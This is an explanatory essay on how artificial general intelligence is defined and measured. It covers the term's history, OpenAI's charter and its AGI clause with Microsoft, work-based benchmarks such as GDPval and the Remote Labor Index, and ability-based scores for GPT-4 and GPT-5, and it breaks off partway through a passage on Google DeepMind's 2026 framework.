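# Defining artificial general intelligence and judging how close it is

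## Where the term came from and what any definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system whose abilities are broad and roughly at or above the human level. People who know the field well disagree about how close today's systems are to it. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, a claim the AGI Society examined in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects it in 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Others think the question is badly put. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) want researchers to stop using the term to guide their work, because a shared word lets people believe they share a goal when they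 don't.

### An old aim with a newer name

The aim of building general intelligence is about as old as the field of AI. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) finds it in the 1955 workshop proposal in which John McCarthy defined "artificial intelligence". McCarthy conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Three years later, Herbert Simon told an audience that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

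It turned out to be much harder than that, and over the following decades most researchers settled for narrow AI, which performs well at one kind of task but cannot carry the skill to others. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) complains that much of the intelligence in a narrow system belongs to the programmer, who works out how to solve the problem, builds the solution in, and has to come back when the problem changes. This complaint helps explain what the word "general" was later meant to restore.

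The term "artificial general intelligence" itself appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is about arms races, and its definition reflects that subject. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason from it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind. His examples include running a factory, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. He cared whether the machine could replace the human brain in the job, and expressly did not require it to be conscious.

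The people who made the term popular didn't know about Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked friends by email for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". (*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly.) The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but philosophers already used that for a thesis about whether a machine really has a mind, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the builders of a chess program as strong as Deep Blue. Goertzel also liked the echo of the general factor in psychology, the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in people's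 scores across many tests. He admitted that "general" overstates the scope, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's earlier use a few years later.

For a while, AGI was an outsiders' term. George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Goertzel on the 1990s, when anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Some of that embarrassment remained in August 2010. An article carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes Hassabis stalling mid-sentence at a conference near San Francisco before naming AGI as what he wanted to build. Companies have since become open about the goal. OpenAI's 2018 charter made AGI the firm's mission and defined it by reference to "economically valuable work". *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models,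 also lists Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek among the companies that intend to build it.

The meaning of AGI narrowed as the term spread. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025) describes the term as originally covering any task a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. The article dates the term to the mid-20th century, though only the goal, not the phrase, is that old. As robotics lagged behind computing, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable ones among those. Each change made the definition easier to meet, which accounts for some of the apparent progress towards AGI.

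The term has also drifted the other way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. So the range of tasks has shrunk while the standard on each task has risen, and two people who have each adopted only one of these changes will not settle an argument about "AGI".

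### Breadth and level

Musser treats the level of a system's intelligence and its generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were barely articulate but could be given almost any request that fits into words. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists other narrow systems that are arguably superhuman in a single domain, including Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist.

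José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have tried to distinguish capability from generality precisely, in a definition that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reproduce in a survey of competing accounts. They define an agent's capability as how far up the scale of task difficulty it can reach on average, and its generality as how its successes are spread across tasks. An agent is fully general if it can do all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty, whatever that level is. A machine that could do every easy task but no hard ones would therefore be fully general, even though it would not be very useful.

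Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also separate the two, but they define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. A system's breadth therefore depends on the level chosen. The same model may be broad by the standard of an unskilled adult and narrow by the standard of an expert. The choice of level matters a good deal for systems with a "jagged" profile, which do very well on some tasks and badly on others that humans find no harder, because their breadth shrinks abruptly as the standard rises.

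Agüera y Arcas thinks breadth alone is enough for a system to count as AGI, so he dates AGI to the arrival of language models several years ago. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet, or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. The two could agree on every test score and still disagree about AGI, because Bach also considers how much data and computing power a system needs to gain its abilities and use them.

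### The choices behind a verdict

Judging whether a system is AGI requires an operational definition, one that states what to measure and what result counts as a pass. Anyone who writes one must make at least five choices, and people often make several of them without noticing.

A definition of AGI must specify which tasks count. Gubrud's includes work in factories and cockpits. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test also requires physical work, since a machine must enter an ordinary American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. METR excludes physical work and reserves "AGI" for AI that can take over nearly all other work to the standard of an expert, even complicated projects that run for months. A system without a body could therefore meet METR's definition but would fail Wozniak's test.

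A definition must also specify which humans the system is compared with. In the survey by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers asks for intelligence at least equal to an average human's, while Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar ask for a machine that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) requires a system to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. At the upper end of this range, a system would have to beat the top expert in every field, a standard no single person meets, because nobody is the best lawyer, chemist and programmer at once.

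A definition must also quantify how well a system has to perform relative to the comparison group. The Google DeepMind scale, as METR summarises it, runs from matching unskilled people to outperforming 100% of skilled ones, and a definition can set the threshold anywhere along it. A definition must separately specify how consistent the system has to be. A system that gets nine cases in ten right would do well in most exams, but no one would let it run a payroll unattended. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes reliability comparable to a human's in his definition.

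The aggregation rule, which combines results on many tasks into one verdict, deserves more attention than it gets. An average lets strong results on some tasks offset weak results on others, while a minimum depends only on the worst result. Counting rules fall in between. Marcus once proposed five tasks, with a pass for any single system that managed three. He and Miles Brundage later proposed ten tasks with a pass mark of eight, a version the AGI Society includes in its review of proposed tests. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig decline to combine results at all and want a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes or no.

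A definition must also settle the conditions of the test, which can greatly change the result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests, according to the AGI Society. Cost also varies widely. On an earlier ARC benchmark, OpenAI's o3 model needed about $30 per task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, Science News reported. A definition should also settle how much human supervision is allowed, whether speed counts (Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster), and whether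 the system must learn on the job. Hassabis treats learning on the job as one of the missing pieces, since today's models do not automatically update what they know when they meet something new.

### One system, several verdicts

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a system, a typical adult and a professional in the relevant trade each attempt the same five tasks many times. The figures are percentages of successful attempts.

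| Task | System | Typical adult | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a legal dispute | 92 | 50 | 85 |
| Find and fix a software fault | 90 | 5 | 80 |
| Solve a set of school maths problems | 98 | 40 | 95 |
| Learn a new office procedure over a week | 45 | 80 | 90 |
| Assemble a flat-pack shelf | 10 | 85 | 98 |

If the system's average score across all five tasks is compared with the typical adult's, the system passes, 67 to 52. If it must instead match the adult on every task, it fails because it scores lower on two of the five. The average doesn't show this because the system's 85-point lead in fixing software more than offsets its 75-point deficit on the shelf task.

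Switching the comparison to the professional should make the test harder, and it does when scores are averaged (67 against about 90). But if the rule is three tasks out of five, the system passes, because it beats the professional at law, software and maths. So it can pass against professionals and fail against ordinary adults, depending on how the results are combined. In this example the aggregation rule affects the result more than the comparison group does, although people usually argue about the comparison group.

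A definition limited to non-physical work would leave out the shelf, but the system would still fail the every-task rule because it learns the office procedure worse than the adult does. Suppose an engineer then changes the harness so that the system can keep notes from one day to the next, and its score on the procedure rises from 45 to 88. It now beats the typical adult on all four remaining tasks and beats the professional on average, 92 to 87.5. It still misses the strictest standard, matching the professional on every task, by two points. The model itself has not changed. If keeping notes also made the system more expensive to run than the employee, it would again fail a definition with a cost condition.

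The complaint that the question is badly put is partly fair, because no further testing of this system would show which set of choices is right. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was already calling arguments over whether machines may surpass humans in general intelligence "ill-framed and therefore sterile". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that the choices reflect political, social and ethical priorities that technical language tends to hide. Leaving out the shelf, for example, is a judgement about whose work matters. But the complaint applies only to the bare question "is this AGI?". Once someone has fixed the tasks, the people, the pass mark, the rule and the conditions, whether a given system passes is a question of fact, though often expensive to answer.

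Real evidence seldom fills the whole table. Hernández-Orallo complained to Science News that developers often publish a single accuracy figure per benchmark, without breaking down which kinds of question the model got wrong. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, warns against treating saturation of that benchmark as proof of AGI. The news more often concerns a domain milestone, a stated achievement in one field, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A milestone fills in at most one row of the table. For example, David Rein, a computer scientist at METR, told Science News that even passing the bar exam brilliantly gives few guarantees that a model will perform like an expert in the messy conditions where lawyers work.

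## Definitions based on work and economic effect

Defining AGI by the work itself avoids the gap between performance on exams and performance at work. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 does this, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is appealing because employers already put a price on work, so nobody has to decide from first principles which mental abilities matter. In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead, typically once the project has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to know what counts as success, and the charter contains no rule for this beyond the definition.

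### What the charter's words leave open

Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work depends on whether work is counted in tasks, whole jobs or working hours. Imagine an economy of ten occupations with ten tasks each, and a system that outperforms people at nine of the ten tasks in every occupation. The system outperforms people at 90% of tasks, which is easily "most", but it can't take over any whole job, because every occupation still needs a person for the tenth task. If that task fills half of everyone's working day, the system's share of working hours is exactly 50%, which falls just short of "most".

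AI systems that complete the same share of projects can differ in the dollar value of their work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems real freelance projects worth $143,991 in total. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects acceptably, but the projects Sonnet 4.5 completed were worth $1,280, while Grok 4's were worth $858.

The charter also doesn't specify which period's work counts. If it means the jobs of 2018, a system could eventually qualify by doing things that hardly anyone still pays for. If it means current jobs, the standard gets harder to meet as the system succeeds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, point out that automation lowers the cost of a task and therefore its value, while people move on to tasks that machines can't yet do. The mix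 of paid work is already changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, reports shifting demand for freelance services and new combinations of skills.

The date matters more for some systems than for others. The electronic calculator replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs those people took next. Mazeika and colleagues think an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without special tuning for those tasks, could probably also do the next jobs of the people it replaced, because it would need much the same general skills as they have. For a system like that, the two readings give nearly the same answer.

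"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or price. Survey definitions such as that of high-level machine intelligence are more specific, requiring the machine to be both better and cheaper.

"Autonomous" is the hardest word to test. It could mean only that the system receives a complete brief and returns finished work without help. It could also mean that the system works out what the client wants, asks questions, spends money and acts on the results, which takes permission as well as ability. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a medical researcher, a job no AI can fully do, however able it is, because society won't let it run large experiments on people. "Highly" implies a degree of autonomy but gives no way to measure it. If a firm saved a lot of money by using AI but had an expert check every piece of work and redo the bad ones, it would be unclear whether the AI was an autonomous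 worker or a good tool.

### The contract with Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on these words. The programmer Simon Willison's history of the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), starts with their partnership of July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public standard for deciding this was the charter's comparison of machines with people at work. OpenAI stood to benefit if AGI came early, and Microsoft if it came late.

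A later version replaced the comparison with a sum of money. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on an agreement from the previous year, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profits, but profits depend on prices, costs and competitors as much as on what a model can do. A highly capable model might earn very little if rivals copied it within months, and a narrow product could earn billions if it had no competition. The reported wording also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would have had to forecast the earnings. The figure was based on what investors were owed, not on an estimate of what general intelligence would earn.

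In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The date was the only part that anyone could apply without argument. The agreement settled who would decide whether AGI had been reached, which earlier versions had left to the two companies or their lawyers, but it did much less to settle the criteria. Experts disagree about whether AGI requires physical work, reliability or learning on the job, and they would have brought those disagreements to the panel.

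On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced terms with Microsoft that depend only on dates and money. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers that the AGI clause is gone, which is the natural reading. The new terms are easy to apply because they no longer require anyone to judge whether AGI has been reached. A day earlier, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) had restated OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without defining AGI. An older OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, used different wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

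### Definitions by effect on the world

The profit threshold is one of several attempts to define advanced AI by its consequences. METR also lists 10% growth in the world economy, an idea from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who have both written about forecasting AI, prefer the term "transformative AI", which METR describes as centred on societal change comparable to the industrial revolution.

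A definition based on economic effect does not depend on the abilities of any single system. A thousand narrow systems, such as one that designs drugs and another that routes freight, could together transform the world without any of them being general. A machine that could do every human job would transform nothing if the law prohibited its use, or if it cost more than the people it might replace. This kind of definition suits people who care mainly about consequences, because it avoids the argument over whether abilities such as making coffee count. However, no test on the day of release can show whether a system qualifies, and forecasters still need some theory of how abilities turn into effects.

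Thresholds for economic effect can also be inconsistent with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor note that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3%. The Industrial Revolution is the benchmark for transformative AI, yet it would not meet Nadella's threshold of 10% growth.

### Testing AI on paid work

Abilities can be tested earlier than effects, and two groups have tried to build a fair sample of paid work to test them on. For OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. The resulting 44 occupations are about 5% of the 831 in the national wage data,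 but the people in them earn $3 trillion a year, so anyone sampling work must again decide how to count "most".

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. One asks an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer to prepare a quote for a prospective client, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards that have to be found on the web. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For grading, other experts in the same occupation compare unlabelled work from a human and a model, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Graders could still recognise a model by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. On the 220 tasks that the team graded this way, the best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic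 value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 projects that professionals have already completed. Mazeika and colleagues collected them mostly by buying old work samples from freelancers on Upwork. One project was a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another was a set of interior designs for an apartment. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than about $200. An AI system gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

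At launch in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%. Many of the failures were crude. Nearly 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files, and some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The figures have since risen quickly. In July 2026, Clark (2026) reported a top rate of 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham learned that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise each draft. Fable 5 also had $150 per project, three times the usual budget, because it costs more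 to run. But Opus 4.8 ran in the same software and scored about half as much, so the model itself probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI output with professionals' work on economically valuable tasks and count a tie as a success. A reader who saw only one of these results might think AI had already passed the charter's threshold or was still decades away from it, depending on which one they saw.

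Most of the difference seems to come from the kind of work each benchmark tests. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which end in text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web viewer, including back-end programming, so it leans towards design, animation, architecture and sound, where models are generally weaker. Mazeika and colleagues add that many failures occurred because systems couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a 3D scene or playing a game. In one later project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

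Brand and Burnham also point to the longer human working times on the Remote Labor Index, but the newer results count against this reasoning. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates within the index do not fall as human working time rises. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

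GDPval scores may also depend on who grades the work. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about whether GDPval's experts judge as a paying customer would or go by superficial qualities. Replacing the experts with an AI makes this problem worse. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with the 6.25% found by human evaluators, though it still ranked the models correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also uses an AI judge for its more recent GDPval scores, which Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1,890 points in June 2026. The judge awards points by comparing models with one another, so the scores are useful for ranking models but do not show how often a model beats a professional.

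Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests much of what "highly autonomous" implies. In both, the system receives everything it needs at the start and submits its work once, with no changes to the request midway and no colleagues to consult. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, performance fell. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even with top scores on these benchmarks, people would keep their jobs but spend more of their time delegating and checking. A score of 74% on GDPval covers most of a sample of tidy, solitary, digital tasks, which is much less than most economically valuable work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so the lower score of 15.8% does not estimate the share of all remote work that AI can do.

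### Whether AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor think that better sampling would not solve the problem. In a May 2025 essay, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is unmistakable and has immediate effects. They expect AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects. Before a capable model can change the economy, companies have to build products around it, workers have to learn to use them, firms have to reorganise and legislators have to adapt the law. With electricity and computers, this took decades. A system's effect therefore depends on choices that people have not yet made when it is released, so it could only be labelled "AGI" in retrospect. They argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

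They also call it a category error to test a system in a laboratory against the charter's definition, because the definition describes the state of the world. This is right if "outperform" means that machines are doing the work across the economy, but less convincing if it means that they could do it. A freelance project comes with a brief, a price and a finished example, so an evaluator can judge whether a client would accept the AI's version long before any firm reorganises itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no simulation can reproduce the mess of real work convincingly enough. The gaps in both benchmarks support their view for most salaried jobs, but much less for freelance projects.

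Patwardhan and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same history of slow adoption. Because statistics on adoption and growth lag years behind an invention, they want to measure capability directly to get an earlier warning. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't establish what consequences follow from a given score.

Slow adoption matters less, however, if the first industry that AI transforms is AI research. A laboratory that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt anything, and it already has the models, the computers and people who know how to use both. METR lists automated AI research as a possible accelerator that could begin before AGI, and OpenAI expects it to determine the pace of progress within the next few years. Some evidence comes from outside company forecasts. Clark treats models' ability to write GPU kernels,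 the low-level programs that run on AI chips, as a meaningful sign of how well AI can help build itself. But full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds more powerful successors with minimal human guidance, has not happened. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people still select the research goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the process can speed up without limit, because computing power costs money, some abilities may require real-world data, and researchers tend to crowd into fashionable ideas. They admit they could be wrong, and that the process could have sudden effects even if most of the economy adopted AI slowly, so they want early warning systems.

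This concession matters, but it doesn't justify the charter's definition. AI research is a tiny part of all paid work, and a system could automate it while failing at most other jobs, or do most other jobs well but fail at research. Anyone worried about a sudden acceleration would do better to track the automation of AI research directly than to wait for a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

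## Definitions based on the range of human mental abilities

Other definitions are based on mental ability rather than work or profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning the breadth and level of that adult's mental abilities. The definition leaves out physical skill. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

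### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

To turn the definition into a test, Hendrycks and colleagues took a list of mental abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most major clinical intelligence tests. The theory comes from about a century of giving people many different tests and checking which scores rise and fall together. Suppose people who remember lists of digits well also tend to repeat sentences well, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads. A statistical method called factor analysis would attribute the digit and sentence scores to one ability and the shape scores to another. The resulting hierarchy has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

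Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities from this map and give each a weight of 10%. They divide each ability into narrower ones, each worth a fixed number of points. The points add up to an "AGI Score" out of 100, and only a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

Many of the tests are ordinary human exams. A model earns full marks for science by getting the top grade on American high-school Advanced Placement exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology. For induction, it solves Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that require finding the rule behind a grid of shapes. The test uses two private sets of these puzzles, each in pictures and in words. A model gets full marks for matching the 90th percentile of people and none for scoring below the median. Other tests use AI benchmarks with a threshold. To earn the points for not making things up, a model must have a hallucination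 rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the web. On the speed tests, such as closing browser tabs with a mouse, any time the model spends "thinking" counts against it.

Tests of long-term memory storage take longer. A tester might give the model a phone number, a 3,000-word story or the names that go with several faces. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session and asks the model to recall them. The new session prevents the model from rereading the earlier conversation, which would test working memory instead. Some tests last a week and check whether the model still follows a user's preferences without a reminder.

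These are specifications for tests, not a fixed dataset, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best materials available. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the exact questions. It also means two careful graders could reach different totals, and Hendrycks and colleagues publish no margin of error.

### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is worth up to ten points.

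| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition-level algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a grid of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
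| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Close browser tabs quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

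Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained are for sight and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Another 13 are for mathematics and reasoning. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve. Some of the middling scores combine full marks with zeros. GPT-5's four points for working memory include all those available for text but none for sound. Its four points for retrieval are all for producing ideas quickly, because it still made up facts too often to earn the rest.

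In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although GPT-5 had several successors by then. The score of 57 is for a 2025 model, so it can't show how close the best current systems are to artificial general intelligence.

### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead, because a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit its use. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. This is an odd comparison for an average, where strong parts make up for weak ones.

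Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a measure that makes this kind of compensation harder. It uses the generalized mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p} \text{ for } p \neq 0, \qquad M_0 = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}s_i\right)^{1/n}$$

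When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. When *p* is 0, it is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score in the profile.

On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57, but their geometric mean is 0 because it is calculated from the product of the scores, and the score for memory storage is 0.

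Fourati nevertheless reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. Fourati replaces any score below one-millionth with one-millionth, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. (Fourati also starts from a total of 58 instead of 57, which makes little difference here.) On the 0-to-100 scale that Fourati defines, this floor would give GPT-5 about 10. The published figure fits a scale of 0 to 1, on which one-millionth is a hundred times larger relative to the other scores. Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence that a test could detect. But a floor of one percentage point fits that description at least as well, and it would raise the geometric mean to 39. The same model can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 39, depending on how someone treats one zero.

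The averages also respond very differently to improvement. Here is what happens if only GPT-5's memory storage changes:

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 58 | 49 | 37 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 | 49 | 30 |

Fourati uses the rise from 0 to 30 to show that modest progress on the weakest ability can matter more than an arithmetic mean suggests. This is plausible, but nearly all the rise in the geometric mean comes from the first ten points. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, a model could earn those ten points by recalling short passages and phone numbers after two days, while still forgetting every story, face and procedure. It is hard to believe that this would take a system from no generality to nearly half of what AGI requires. The geometric mean gives too much credit for small scores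 above zero, although the arithmetic mean does penalize a zero too little.

Fourati averages the results over every value of *p* from −1 to 1 to avoid depending on a single value. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24. A system with full marks for nine abilities and a true zero for memory storage would score about 36, compared with 90 on the arithmetic mean. Either number could be a fair description, depending on the use. Such a system could answer questions very well for an afternoon, but it would struggle in a job where each day's work depends on what it learned the day before.

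Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Fourati cites these scores in support of the lower numbers because they are closer to GPT-5's 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, since the 24 and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have produced different scores. When Fourati applied the same formula to 17 published benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67. That 67 can't be compared with GPT-5's 24, because none of the 17 benchmarks measures whether a model remembers anything from one session to the next. Fourati accepts that a total means little if the tests leave out an essential ability.

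The choice of average affects only claims about how far away AGI is, not whether a system is AGI under the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100, and every average in Fourati's family reaches 100 only when all ten abilities do. The definition therefore requires a system to score 100 on every ability, even though the published score is an average.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, take the score of 57 to mean that AI is "already halfway to AGI", and expect the rest to need mostly ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. As the essay circulated, he added that newer models had made him more confident. A system could score 95 with only half marks for memory storage. "Halfway" also assumes that the remaining points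 are about as hard to gain as the earlier ones, but GPT-5 gained nothing on storage while gaining 30 points elsewhere. Fourati rejects such fractions altogether, arguing that a system that lacks an essential ability hasn't achieved any particular fraction of AGI. Khoja and Hiscott's forecast could still come true if they are right about the engineering, but the score of 57 doesn't show whether they are.

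### Google DeepMind's levels and its 2026 framework

Google DeepMind started with a grid, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in *Levels of AGI* (2023). It classifies systems as narrow or general on one axis and ranks their performance on the other. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper placed Deep Blue among the narrow virtuosos and ChatGPT among the emerging general systems. The grid let people discuss progress without agreeing on a single threshold for AGI. But a general system only had to reach a level on most mental tasks, and the paper didn't list the tasks, so "most" is as hard to apply here as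 it is in OpenAI's charter.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, try to supply what the grid lacked. Their team at Google DeepMind, which includes Morris and Shane Legg, draws on brain imaging and studies of patients as well as psychological tests. They list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
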